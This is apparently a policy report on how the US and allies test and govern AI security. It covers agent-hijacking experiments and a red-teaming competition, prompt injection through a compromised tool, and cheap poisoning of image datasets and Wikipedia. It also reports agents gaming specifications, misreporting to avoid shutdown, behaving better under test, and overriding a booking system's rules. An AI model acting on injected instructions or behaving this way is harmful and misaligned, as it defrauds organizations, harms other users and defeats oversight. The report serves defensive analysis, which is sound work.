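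American and British testers then developed new attacks together, which raised the best success rate from 11 percent with standard attacks to 81 percent. They designed the attacks on one random set of office tasks and measured them on a separate set, so the increase couldn't come from tailoring the attacks to the tasks used to measure them. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the testers had designed them only for the office. A real attacker often won't know exactly what an agent is working on, and this result suggests that attacks may work without that knowledge.

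The center also looked at five harmful tasks separately. The attacks succeeded 57 percent of the time on average, but the tasks varied widely in both success rate and harm. Getting an agent to run a malicious program can give an attacker control of the computer, which is much more serious than sending a harmless email to a stranger. It was also one of the tasks with a high success rate.

When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80 percent. A single try can be misleading because even an attack that rarely works is likely to succeed eventually. If an attack works 5 percent of the time and each try is independent, the chance that all 25 tries fail is 0.95^25, or about 28 percent, so the attacker has a 72 percent chance of succeeding at least once. An attack that worked 57 percent of the time would be almost certain to succeed within 25 tries. The average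 reached only 80 percent, so some attacks must have failed on all 25 tries.

These results led to better tests fairly quickly. The center published its additions to AgentDojo for anyone to use, and a British library of AI tests now includes them, according to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*.

About a year later, the center helped analyze a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people tried to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that they made over 250,000 attempts and hijacked every model at least once.

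The models differed sharply in how often the attacks worked, and more capable models were not always more secure. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models were particularly likely to work on less resistant ones, but the reverse wasn't true. A tester with little time should therefore start with attacks that have worked on a highly resistant model. The competition is more informative for a buyer than the 2025 experiment because it compares many models and hundreds of people will think of more attacks than one team.

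Guidance has taken longer. NIST keeps a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that defines each kind of attack and lists known defenses. On November 9, 2026, it published a draft of a new edition focused on agents, with comments due by December 18. NIST (2026) based the draft on published research, conversations with experts and its own experts' research, so the hijacking tests are at most one of many sources.

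The security overlays depend on the taxonomy. To write an overlay, NIST matches each attack in the taxonomy with controls from its catalog, notes which controls it assumes an organization already has, and adapts the controls to the scenario. Each entry in NIST's outline has a place for the attack's identification number, so a security officer will be able to look up which attack a control, such as a limit on an agent's access, is meant to stop.

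The volume on agents is the last in NIST's planned order. If NIST keeps to its timetable, organizations will get a final set of controls for agents in 2027, at least two years after the experiment. The model in that experiment was out of date well before then, although the weakness it revealed wasn't. (The United States and its allies have also issued joint guidance on agents.)

The delay is less damaging than it sounds, because good controls don't depend on the details of one model. The competition showed that some attacks will succeed even against the best models. The hospital can prepare for that by letting its agent read referral letters but not send records outside the building, so that an attacker who hijacks the agent gains very little.

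### Who has to use the framework, and who does

No known government-wide rule makes the AI RMF a condition of federal research grants or contracts. An agency can still write it into an individual contract, and the supplier must then follow it. Requiring it for research grants would make little sense, because most of the framework is for organizations that are putting an AI system to use. A professor who studies why models fail, for example, has no patients or customers to protect. Research does, however, supply tests for the framework.

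The security overlays could more easily become legally binding because federal agencies already have to use NIST's catalog of security controls for their own computer systems, and the overlays are instructions for applying that catalog to AI. But under NIST's plan, each organization would decide which of an overlay's controls it needs. Pillsbury advises financial institutions to take part early in the work on agent standards, which may later influence what the government requires of suppliers and how regulators supervise banks.

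There is little evidence of how many organizations use the AI RMF, and a company can truthfully say it uses the framework after adopting three of the 72 recommendations. According to NIST (2025), the State Department wrote its own profile applying the framework to human rights, and Japanese and Arabic translations exist. NIST also collects examples from organizations that have built on the framework. All this shows interest in several countries and industries, but not how many organizations follow it, how much of it they follow, or whether it changes what they do.

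Similar documents elsewhere in government are weak evidence too. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, has written a framework for examining banks' use of AI (OCC, 2026). It covers many of the same subjects as NIST's framework, including testing, human oversight and the risks of buying from outside vendors, but any careful regulator would cover these even without NIST's help.

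The most useful evidence would be a comparison of organizations' AI failures before and after they adopted the framework, or between adopters and similar organizations that didn't adopt it. NIST said in 2023 that it would work with others on ways to measure the framework's effectiveness and share the results, but it has apparently not published any.

### Is the framework too general to check?

A second hospital could test the same triage model and get the same results, but its board could decide that missing 16 percent of urgent patients over 80 is acceptable, record that decision and use the model for everyone. Both hospitals would have governed, mapped, measured and managed the risk, as the AI RMF recommends. An outside inspector could confirm that each has the right paperwork, but would find no grounds in the framework for preferring the first hospital's decision.

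*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, also criticizes American AI policy as a whole for lacking a common hazard scale. The government sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, each with required safeguards, but AI companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. Under the proposal, NIST would work with the Energy Department's laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards for each. Independent examiners inside the companies would then check that the safeguards were in place.

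NIST wrote in the 2023 framework that the recommended actions "do not constitute a checklist", because the acceptable level of risk depends on the use, the industry and the law. More specific requirements belong in profiles or in the rules of each industry. Hospitals, for instance, already have regulators and professional standards.

This is a good answer for most uses of AI. No single error rate could suit both triage and film recommendations, and a detailed checklist might lead the hospital to measure only the listed items and miss its problem with older patients. The banking regulator shows how general and specific guidance can work together by giving examiners illustrative risk tiers for one industry.

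The answer is weaker for frontier models. Only a few companies make them, the models resemble one another, and the worst risks, such as help with a biological weapon, don't depend much on the customer's industry. No existing regulator covers those risks the way a medical regulator covers hospitals. The generative AI profile is no substitute for one, because it is voluntary and suggests actions without requiring any particular level of safety.

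A hazard scale for frontier models would still need tests that can place a model on it. The proposal would have agencies publish the levels within six months, but NIST's guidance on measuring uplift, which a scale for weapons risks would depend on, is still a draft. If agencies set the levels before the methods are settled, they may have to reclassify models whenever the tests improve.

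## How is cybersecurity cooperation with allies organized?

The United States works with allies on cybersecurity through several groups, each with its own members and purpose. The closest cooperation is among the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These agencies publish joint guidance, non-binding security advice that agencies of several countries write and sign. They have no known common budget or joint staff, and none can give another orders. Each government funds its own agency, so a budget cut by one can weaken the work of all five. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks and critical infrastructure, has lost about a third of its staff since January 2025.

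### What each agency may do at home

The Five Eyes grew out of a 1946 agreement between the United States and the United Kingdom to share signals intelligence, information from intercepted communications. Defending civilian networks became part of the partnership much later, and each country arranged it under its own laws.

| Agency | Part of | Main powers at home |
|---|---|---|
| CISA (United States) | Department of Homeland Security | Orders civilian federal agencies to fix security flaws; advises companies and helps those that ask |
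| National Security Agency, NSA (United States) | Defense Department | Gathers signals intelligence; sets security rules for military and intelligence systems |
| National Cyber Security Centre (United Kingdom) | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | Advises and helps with serious attacks; leaves enforcement to each industry's regulator |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Communications Security Establishment | Defends federal networks; with a minister's approval, can work inside an important private network if the owner asks in writing |
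| Australian Cyber Security Centre | Australian Signals Directorate | Advises and helps with attacks; as a last resort, ministers can have it step in at a critical infrastructure company |
| National Cyber Security Centre (New Zealand) | Government Communications Security Bureau | Advises, and protects the networks of important organizations that consent |

If researchers find a serious flaw in a widely used email server, CISA can order the Agriculture Department to install the fix by a certain date, and the NSA can do the same for classified military networks. Neither agency can order a water company in Ohio to install it, so CISA publishes a warning and offers help. The company may also soon have to report attacks. CISA was finalizing a regulation on incident reporting in September 2026, according to Geller (2026) in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*.

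The allies' cyber defenders all work inside signals intelligence agencies. Analysts who watch foreign hackers can pass warnings directly to colleagues, though some companies may hesitate to open their networks to an intelligence agency. Congress kept cyber defense separate from signals intelligence when it created CISA in 2018, but the NSA still holds most of the relevant intelligence, so joint documents often list both agencies along with the FBI. Because the two agencies are separate, a cut to CISA leaves the NSA's links with its foreign counterparts in place.

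### How joint guidance is made

The agencies don't seem to have published their drafting procedure, but the usual pattern is fairly clear from the finished documents. One agency, or sometimes two, writes a draft on a subject it knows well and sends it to its counterparts, who comment and each decide whether to sign. Officials call this "co-sealing" because the signatories' seals go on the cover. The lead agency is usually listed first among the authors, and the others publish the same text on their own websites or link to it.

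The lead agency varies by document. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA led the first major guidelines on AI security in November 2023, which agencies from 18 countries signed. Australia led a guide for organizations that use AI in January 2024, and the NSA led one on deploying AI systems that April. So many countries signed the 2023 guidelines because those outside the Five Eyes can sign a single document without joining any organization.

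The heads of the five agencies also issue joint statements. On June 22, 2026, they warned that frontier models would transform cyberattack and defense within months rather than years, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New Zealand's center published the statement on June 23, local time, and added its own plans. The center was already using frontier models and working with their providers, according to NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action on AI Preparedness*. Each country had to organize and pay for its own response.

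This loose cooperation is quick because nobody has to ratify a treaty, and an agency with doubts about one document can leave its seal off and sign the next. However, companies can legally ignore the advice unless a regulator or contract requires them to follow it. If one agency withdraws from a task, the other four are not obliged to take it on.

### Larger groups and military partnerships

AI also comes up in four other groups that work on cybersecurity.

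| | Members | Legal basis | Money | Main products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes cyber agencies | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, UK, US | Intelligence agreements; no known treaty on cyber defense | Each agency's own budget | Joint guidance, warnings, shared threat intelligence |
| G7 cybersecurity working group | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, UK, US, with the EU | Political statements | No known budget of its own | Joint papers |
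| International Counter Ransomware Initiative | About 70 countries and international organizations | Political statements | Members' own budgets and a fund announced in 2024 | Pledges, guidance, sharing of information about attacks |
| NATO's cyber bodies | 32 allies; the Tallinn center has a separate membership | North Atlantic Treaty of 1949; a separate agreement for the center | NATO's common budgets; the center's members pay for it | Defense of NATO's networks, exercises, research |
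| AUKUS Pillar II | Australia, UK, US | Political agreement of 2021, with looser export rules | Each country's defense budget | Joint trials and military technology |

The G7 working group formed in 2024 under Italy's G7 presidency. It includes the Five Eyes' three largest members, Japan and the main European economies. In 2025, the German and Italian cyber agencies led its work on a "software bill of materials" for AI, a list of the models, data and software in a system. A hospital with such a list could check whether a newly discovered flaw affects its triage model.

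The White House started the International Counter Ransomware Initiative in 2021 to fight criminals who lock an organization's files and demand payment. It is the largest of these groups and includes many countries that have no military alliance with the United States. It is best known for a 2023 statement against governments paying ransoms. AI has been a smaller part of its work, though members announced a project that year on using AI against ransomware.

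Unlike the Five Eyes cyber agencies, NATO has a treaty, common budgets and a permanent staff. Its technical agency protects the alliance's own networks, and in 2024 the allies agreed to set up a cyber defense center at NATO's military headquarters in Belgium. Each ally is responsible for its own national networks, so NATO's staff would not ordinarily repair the computers of a Polish power company, for example.

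NATO accredits the research and training center in Tallinn, Estonia, but the center's member countries fund it, including some outside the alliance. The center runs Locked Shields, a yearly exercise in which national teams defend a fictional country's networks against live attacks. NATO's main AI policy is a strategy it revised in 2024, partly to improve the testing of military AI.

AUKUS is mostly known for its plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, but its Pillar II covers advanced technology, including AI, autonomous machines, cyber tools, quantum technology and hypersonic weapons. In a 2023 trial in Britain, the three member countries flew drones that shared AI models for recognizing military vehicles, and engineers retrained the models during flight. The main purpose of such work is to build weapons and sensors, though it may also make AI more reliable on a battlefield.

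### Checking the $40 million for AUKUS

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Bill Summary* is the source of reports that Congress added $40 million for AUKUS technology in FY2026. It describes the money as an increase for Pillar II research "above the budget request". The summary needs checking because it puts the bill's increase for security cooperation at $819 billion, an obvious error in a bill worth $838.7 billion.

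The explanatory statement, published as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*, has two increases that add up to $40 million:

- $10 million for "AUKUS capability development", in a budget line called International Innovation Initiatives. The administration requested $173.0 million for that line, and Congress provided $183.0 million.
- $30 million for "international initiatives" at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in technology from commercial companies.

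The second increase, which isn't labeled AUKUS, is very probably the rest of the $40 million, because in its summary the committee mentions more opportunities for the three countries to work through the Defense Innovation Unit. An earlier Senate version of the bill would have added only $20 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee.

The Pentagon can spend each increase only on the purpose listed in the explanatory statement's table, so it has to spend the $10 million on AUKUS but could apparently spend the $30 million on projects with Japan or Norway. The two increases total $40 million in FY2026 appropriations, of which $10 million is reserved for AUKUS by name. The statement doesn't give a total for Pillar II. Neither increase is specifically for AI or cybersecurity, so neither belongs in an estimate of spending on AI safety research.

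### Who directs the American side

The National Cyber Director, whose White House post Congress created in 2021, advises the president and coordinates cyber policy across the government. The director's office released the national strategy in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *White House Releases National Cyber Strategy*. But the director doesn't command the agencies that work with allies every day. CISA answers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department. The State Department negotiates with foreign governments on cyber policy, and the Defense Department manages the American share of Pillar II.

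A British official discussing a new kind of AI-assisted attack may need to speak to CISA about protecting hospitals, the NSA about the hackers' identity, the FBI about arresting them and the State Department about a public statement. In Britain, the official's own center could answer the first two questions with help from colleagues at GCHQ. Dividing the work this way lets each US agency concentrate on its specialty, but it makes coordination in Washington more important.

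*President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* offers little detail on how cybersecurity cooperation with allies should work, and it names no alliance or federal agency. The White House released the document on March 6, 2026, and its six pillars mirror earlier administrations' policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026).

The clearest passage on allies in the White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) states that "the distribution of cost and responsibility must be fair" between the United States and allies with democratic values. The strategy gives no formula for a fair share, so one government could read the sentence as a request to spend more on its own defenses, and another as a request to join American operations against hackers. The White House also promised to work with allies to create "real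 risk" for adversaries, which fits the strategy's emphasis on offensive operations.

In its strategy, the White House wants to secure AI data centers and models, use AI agents to defend networks, and "call out and frustrate" the spread of foreign AI platforms that censor or spy on their users. It expects diplomats to make sure AI "advances innovation and global stability". The strategy does not commit the US to joint research with allies or to joint testing of models, which the AI institutes handle through a separate network.

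The White House left actions and resources to later documents. EDUCAUSE, a higher education technology association, noted in its summary, *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy*, that the administration had no detailed plan for how CISA would meet its responsibilities with its reduced capacity.

### CISA's budget

The administration has twice asked Congress for less money for CISA than the agency had in FY2025. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* gives the FY2027 request and compares it with earlier years, so two of the other figures below can be calculated from it. The FY2026 appropriation comes from Briefly's January description of the bill, *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain 'sufficient' staffing levels*.

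| Fiscal year and status | CISA's budget |
|---|---|
| FY2025 continuing resolution | About $2.88 billion |
| FY2026 budget request | About $2.38 billion |
| FY2026 appropriation | About $2.6 billion |
| FY2027 budget request | $2.49 billion |

Congress accepted a little over half of the cut the administration wanted for FY2026. It enacted the homeland security bill months after the one that funds NIST because of a dispute over immigration enforcement, and the department shut down a second time in the meantime.

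That delay helps explain why published figures for the FY2027 cut vary. One budget document put it at $707 million and another at $361 million, and CyberScoop suggested that they used different starting points because the FY2026 bill wasn't law yet. The Congressional Research Service puts the cut at $386 million from FY2025. Compared with what Congress eventually provided for FY2026, the cut is about $110 million. For now CISA, like NIST, is running on the stopgap law.

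### Staff losses

CISA's workforce has shrunk much more than its budget. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 employees had left or lost their jobs between the time President Trump took office and August 2026. MeriTalk reported that CISA had 3,732 positions but only 2,389 employees in January 2026, and that the head count fell again during the department's shutdown. The FY2027 request would eliminate 867 positions, leaving 2,865, still 476 more than the number of employees in January.

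Congress tried to stop the decline. In the explanatory statement for *Public Law 119-86*, the FY2026 homeland security law, appropriators told CISA to keep enough staff for its legal duties and listed "international partners" among those it must be able to serve, CyberScoop reported. They also provided $20 million for hiring. Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026) reports that this money is split equally among five programs. All five concern domestic defense or technical work, such as hunting for intruders, rather than international cooperation.

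CISA has begun to hire again. Geller reported in September that the agency was preparing to hire about 250 people to rebuild core teams. Those recruits would replace about a quarter of the staff it had lost, assuming head count stayed at its January level.

In late August, CISA stopped offering six kinds of free security assessments to operators of critical infrastructure, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). The agency called them redundant. CISA had an acting director at the time. The Senate scheduled a November 19 hearing on the president's nominee to lead the agency, Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the software company Palantir.

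### What happened to the international work

Before the cuts, CISA planned to expand its role abroad. In its international plan for 2025 and 2026, CISA (2025) set out to strengthen foreign systems that American infrastructure depends on and to better understand shared threats. For example, an attack that closes a foreign port can stop deliveries to American factories even if every computer in the United States is safe.

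International Affairs, a unit of CISA's Stakeholder Engagement Division, was responsible for much of this work. In mid-October 2025, during the government shutdown, almost all of the division's 95 employees received layoff notices, and International Affairs was due to have no staff by early December, according to four people familiar with the matter who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive. The unit had arranged meetings and information sharing with other countries and trained their cyber experts. Some of its projects came from agreements that American presidents had signed with foreign leaders, and all of that work stopped. The shutdown had already cut off the division's contact with its foreign partners, who had to learn about CISA's retreat from the press.

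The law that ended the shutdown in November 2025 canceled layoffs that agencies had started during it, so the office may not have closed on schedule. It is unclear how many people, if any, returned. The administration still wants to end the work. Its FY2027 request would eliminate 120 of the division's 145 positions, including the international affairs offices, according to MeriTalk. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, also lists international affairs among the activities that would receive no funding. The administration argues that CISA should concentrate on protecting critical infrastructure at home.

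Some of the cooperation continues. Cybersecurity Dive expected the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a different part of CISA, to keep coordinating with foreign partners during major hacking campaigns. CISA also took part in the Five Eyes statement of June 2026. A joint statement requires a few experts and an official authorized to approve it, so an agency can keep signing them long after losing the staff who ran training courses and followed up on agreements.

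The damage is therefore probably smallest for the other four members of the Five Eyes, whose agencies have their own links with the NSA. Countries outside the partnership have more to lose. If a small ally's power grid runs on the same equipment as an American one, its engineers may learn of a flaw from joint guidance but still need someone to show them how to find and fix it. Providing that help was part of International Affairs' job. American utilities also benefited when a foreign partner caught an attack early and told CISA.

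## What does allied guidance on AI security tell organizations to do?

The allied cyber agencies advise organizations to protect AI systems as they would other software, limit what those systems can access, and prepare for them to fail. They recommend using AI agents only for low-risk tasks. All of this advice is voluntary.

### Five documents since 2023

The agencies have published the advice in stages, with a different subject each time.

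| Subject and date | Signatories | Main readers | New point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI development, November 2023 | 23 agencies from 18 countries | Providers of AI systems | Security at every stage of a system's life |
| Secure deployment, April 2024 | 7 agencies from the Five Eyes | Organizations that run AI built by others | Protecting the model's parameters and the computers around it |
| AI data security, May 2025 | 6 agencies from the Five Eyes, none from Canada | Organizations that use AI in daily operations | Poisoned and outdated data |
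| AI in industrial control systems, December 2025 | 9 agencies from 7 countries | Operators of critical infrastructure | Keeping language models out of safety decisions |
| AI agents, May 2026 | 6 agencies from the Five Eyes | Developers, vendors and operators of agents | Limiting what an agent can do on its own |

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA led the first document, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Seventeen companies and research groups contributed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The document's most important idea is that AI providers should be responsible for their customers' security, because a customer, such as a hospital that buys a chatbot, usually can't inspect the model. The agencies want providers to make the safest settings the default and tell customers about any risks that remain.

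NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is for organizations that run somebody else's model on their own computers. Anyone who copies a model's parameters gets the result of expensive training for free. The guidance therefore recommends keeping the parameters in isolated storage that no employee can open alone. It also warns against running a downloaded model on the main network before inspecting it in a separate area.

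Some huge image collections used for training are lists of web addresses. When the owner of a listed site lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and put different pictures at the same addresses. According to NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), an attacker could often buy enough of a collection to poison it for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. An inexpensive defense is for the collection's curators to publish a hash for each picture, a short code calculated from the file, and for developers to discard any download that doesn't match its hash.

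Hashes are less useful against a second attack, which targets Wikipedia. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages at known times, so an attacker can make false edits just before a page is copied and have them included before anyone corrects them. The poisoned copy would still match its hash. Researchers estimated that this attack could poison up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia. The agencies suggest copying pages in random order or holding edits for review before they are included.

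Mistakes in industrial control systems can injure people. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such systems. The agencies prefer that a plant send data out to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the plant's systems. In their example, a model predicts generator failures 30 days ahead so that staff can plan repairs. An attacker who took over such a model could give the staff bad advice but couldn't use it to switch off the generator.

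The May 2026 guide to agents is the most detailed of the five on what can go wrong. The heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies followed it in June with a short statement on frontier models.

### Five kinds of risk from agents

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, divides the risks of agentic AI into five categories and gives a scenario for each.

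- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs. A calendar agent that can read everyone's meetings, not just its user's, is a simple case.
- Design and configuration risks come from a poor setup. A customer service agent checks its permissions only when it starts up. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to it, uses the old permissions to reach customers' accounts, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.
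- Behavior risks come from what the agent does with its access. A dishonest employee asks an agent that installs security updates to "clean up the firewall logs" as well. The agent deletes the evidence because it has permission to, although the employee doesn't.
- Structural risks come from connecting many agents and tools. A small flaw makes several agents hand tasks back and forth until the system is overloaded. One agent then invents a result, the next accepts it as true, and another picks a malicious tool.
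- Accountability risks come from not knowing who or what caused a mistake. Several agents together approve a wrong payment, each having made part of the decision, and their separate logs don't show where it went wrong.

The behavior category overlaps most with AI safety research because some of these failures can happen without an attacker. An agent told to keep a server running as much as possible might turn off security updates because they require restarts. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means that the agent meets the literal goal but defeats its purpose. The agencies also warn that an agent may try to avoid being shut down by misreporting its actions, or may behave better during tests. Official advice to security officers, including those at water companies, now covers these problems, which were once mostly concerns of AI safety researchers.

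### An agent that handles purchasing

The agencies' main scenario for privilege risks is an organization that lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, the organization gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews those permissions only when it installs the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output without checking it.

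An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses. The agencies don't specify the tool, but suppose it looks up delivery dates. When the agent queries it for the arrival date of some desks, the tool returns a date along with an instruction to change the supplier's bank details and pay its $40,000 invoice. If the hijacking works, the agent follows the instruction.

The attacker had no permission to pay anyone, but the agent did. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem. It is hard to notice because the log shows an authorized agent paying a known supplier.

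The guide's measures could stop this attack at several points. The organization could allow only tools that it has checked, and have ordinary software reject any answer from the delivery tool that isn't a date. It could let the agent read contracts but not change them, and have a separate agent make payments. That agent would get a credential that covers one payment and expires when the job is done. The system would also check permissions on every request instead of only at the start.

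The agencies want a person to approve in advance each action that could do serious damage. The people who design or run the system should decide which actions need approval, since an agent that could decide this might skip the step. Afterward, logs that the agent cannot edit would help investigators find the false instruction, and a second monitoring system could compare the agent's reports with what happened.

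These measures differ in strength. For moderately risky actions, the agencies suggest having several AI agents approve together. This may add less protection than it seems to, because a false instruction that every agent reads may fool them all. Human approval is better, but it becomes less reliable when there are many requests, since a manager who gets 200 a day will stop reading them closely.

Limiting access is the most dependable protection because it works even after the agent has been tricked. But an employee then has to do some of the work the organization bought the agent to handle, such as changing bank details.

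### Start small and expect surprises

The agencies advise organizations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering simpler solutions first. If nobody reads a weekly report, for example, the organization can stop producing it instead of having an agent write it.

An organization can then expand an agent's role in steps. The purchasing agent might begin by drafting orders for office supplies that an employee checks and sends. If the drafts are good for a few months, it could place orders under $200 with approved suppliers, and later perhaps larger ones. The agencies recommend evaluating the agent throughout and taking access away if it fails.

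The agencies are cautious mainly because tests of agents are still unreliable and agents are unpredictable. Small changes in wording can alter test results, and a test covers only some of the conditions of real use. An agent can also respond to the same request with different actions on different days. Until tests and standards improve, the agencies want organizations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to prioritize containment and the ability to undo mistakes over efficiency.

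In August 2026, an AI assistant asked to book gym classes in Australia altered the booking system to reserve places earlier than the rules allowed, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. The Australian Cyber Security Centre linked the case to its warning about specification gaming. Giving an agent a seemingly low-risk task is not enough to make it safe if it can access other people's records. The damage in this case was minor, but the same behavior in a hospital's surgery scheduling system could have been dangerous.

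The agencies recommend classifying each action by its possible impact, its likelihood and whether anyone can reverse it, but they don't say exactly what counts as low-risk. The guide's introduction recommends agents only for low-risk tasks, while its conclusion treats such tasks as a starting point, so it is unclear how long the restriction should last. An agent that approves payments would probably not count as low-risk, so many of the guide's safeguards are for uses that its introduction advises against. Those safeguards are still useful, because agents already do important work in infrastructure and defense, and some organizations will ignore the stricter advice.

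### How the guidance compares with the AI RMF

The AI RMF is for any organization that builds or uses AI, while the allied documents have narrower audiences. The guide to agents marks each group of measures as mainly for developers, vendors or operators, so a company that only buys agents can skip much of it. According to the NSA's press release, NSA (2024), the 2024 document is intended for defense contractors and the owners of national security systems. The agencies leave fairness, bias and ethics out of the document on industrial systems and refer readers to the AI RMF for those subjects.

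The allied advice is also much more specific about security than the AI RMF. Under the AI RMF, the purchasing organization would evaluate its agent's security and record the results. The agencies tell the organization to replace permanent passwords with ones that expire, encrypt traffic between agents and prevent agents from editing logs.

The guide to agents has more than 100 recommended practices and does little to rank them, so a small company may not know which to do first. Like the AI RMF, the guide doesn't set a minimum standard for passing.

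The guidance's references are evidence of how well the government coordinates its research with its allied cybersecurity work. If the agencies drew directly on federally funded AI safety research, the references should include some of it.

| Document | Use of the AI RMF | Research cited |
|---|---|---|
| Secure development, 2023 | Further reading | NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks on AI; a few outside papers |
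| Secure deployment, 2024 | Source on assessing risk and testing models | A paper on testing generative AI by attacking it |
| Data security, 2025 | Source of the six stages in an AI system's life | A Homeland Security study; NIST's taxonomy; several academic papers |
| Industrial systems, 2025 | Source of the definition of risk; recommended to readers | No research papers |
| Agents, 2026 | Further reading | MIT's methods for analyzing failures in complex systems |

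All five documents refer to NIST's AI RMF. The connection to NIST is strongest in the 2025 document on data, where NIST wrote 17 of the 34 works cited. But only four of those 17 are about AI. Most of the others are standards for things like encryption and digital signatures, which the agencies would need for any guide to protecting data. One citation seems to be a mistake, because the source given for a sentence on managing AI data is a NIST publication on digital signatures.

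Direct links to the research programs are much harder to find. None of the documents cites the AI Cyber Challenge or TrojAI, although all five warn about poisoned data. The figures on poisoning Wikipedia and image collections come from a 2023 paper by researchers the NSA describes as "industry professionals". Some of the cited academic papers may have had federal grants, but the reference lists don't name funders.

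The guide to agents cites no tests by CAISI or its British counterpart, which is the most surprising omission. Hijacking is one of its main subjects, and American and British government testers had published their hijacking experiments in January 2025, more than a year before the guide came out. The guide also gives no sources for its warnings that agents may deceive people or act differently under test.

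The public record suggests that NIST's finished frameworks and standards reach the allied agencies fairly reliably, while results from federally funded experiments may not. A missing citation doesn't prove that the agencies were unaware of the tests, since practical guides often cite few sources and the agencies' experts may have seen the tests or discussed them with the testers.

### Is the advice too generic or too cautious?

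SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called the first guidelines "a curious collection of common sense suggestions" that repeated long-established security principles. That is fair for much of the 2023 document, in which the agencies tell developers to know their suppliers, keep records and plan for incidents. It is less fair for the later guidelines, which include advice that was not standard practice in corporate security, such as checking pictures against hashes before training on them.

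The agencies would accept part of the criticism. In the guide to agents, they argue that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems" and that organizations should protect them through their existing security programs. The purchasing scenario supports this, since the old rule of giving each user only the access they need would prevent most of the harm. Familiar advice can still be worth repeating if organizations aren't following it. In Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT*, the security company e2e-assure warned that protections in industrial systems lag behind official advice while attackers already exploit AI, though it has a commercial interest in saying so.

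Another objection is that the advice slows useful adoption. Agents save the most time on work that matters, so a company that uses them only for trivial tasks may gain little. Attackers are not bound by the advice, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) reported that they build AI models into their operations to scout targets and develop tools. Defenders who wait for mature standards could fall behind.

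CISA and its partners justified the caution by noting that organizations were already putting agents into mission-critical environments (CISA, 2026). In a follow-up published on July 24, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) advised balancing innovation with security and argued that careful deployment brings the greatest benefits. In cyber defense, caution need not always slow adoption. An agent that reads network logs and alerts a person to suspicious activity doesn't need permission to change anything, so a company could adopt it quickly while limiting the harm it could do. The advice is a greater drawback where speed depends on letting the agent act, such as when an infected computer must be cut off overnight.

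### Who follows it

Uptake of the guidance is visible mostly in other documents. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists the 2023 and 2024 documents among its references, which gives British companies another reason to read them. The law firm A&O Shearman summarized the guide to agents for clients in *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. The agencies' own 2024 document also expands on two of the four stages in their 2023 guidelines.

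This shows that governments and lawyers have read the guidance, but not that any company has acted on it, for example by removing an agent's access to its bank account. Guidelines need no legislation, as Paul Brucciani of the security company WithSecure noted in Professional Security, and nobody has to report whether they follow them. A regulator could change that by requiring banks or power companies to show which measures they use, and insurers could by asking about agents' permissions before selling a policy.

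## How do the United States and its allies test AI models and fund research together?

The United States and its allies share testing methods and sometimes test the same model, but each government generally pays for its own part. Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network of government AI institutes that has run three joint testing exercises, but the United States took part only in the first. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works more closely with its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the two began testing unreleased American models together in 2024. Joint funding is rarer, and no US agency is known to have paid into a research fund shared with allies.

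### A network that dropped "safety" from its name

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. That November, in San Francisco, they launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as its first chair. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which includes every Five Eyes country except New Zealand.

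The network is a forum for technical staff and has no power over AI companies. According to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024), the network's members chose four priorities: safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and sharing information with more of the world.

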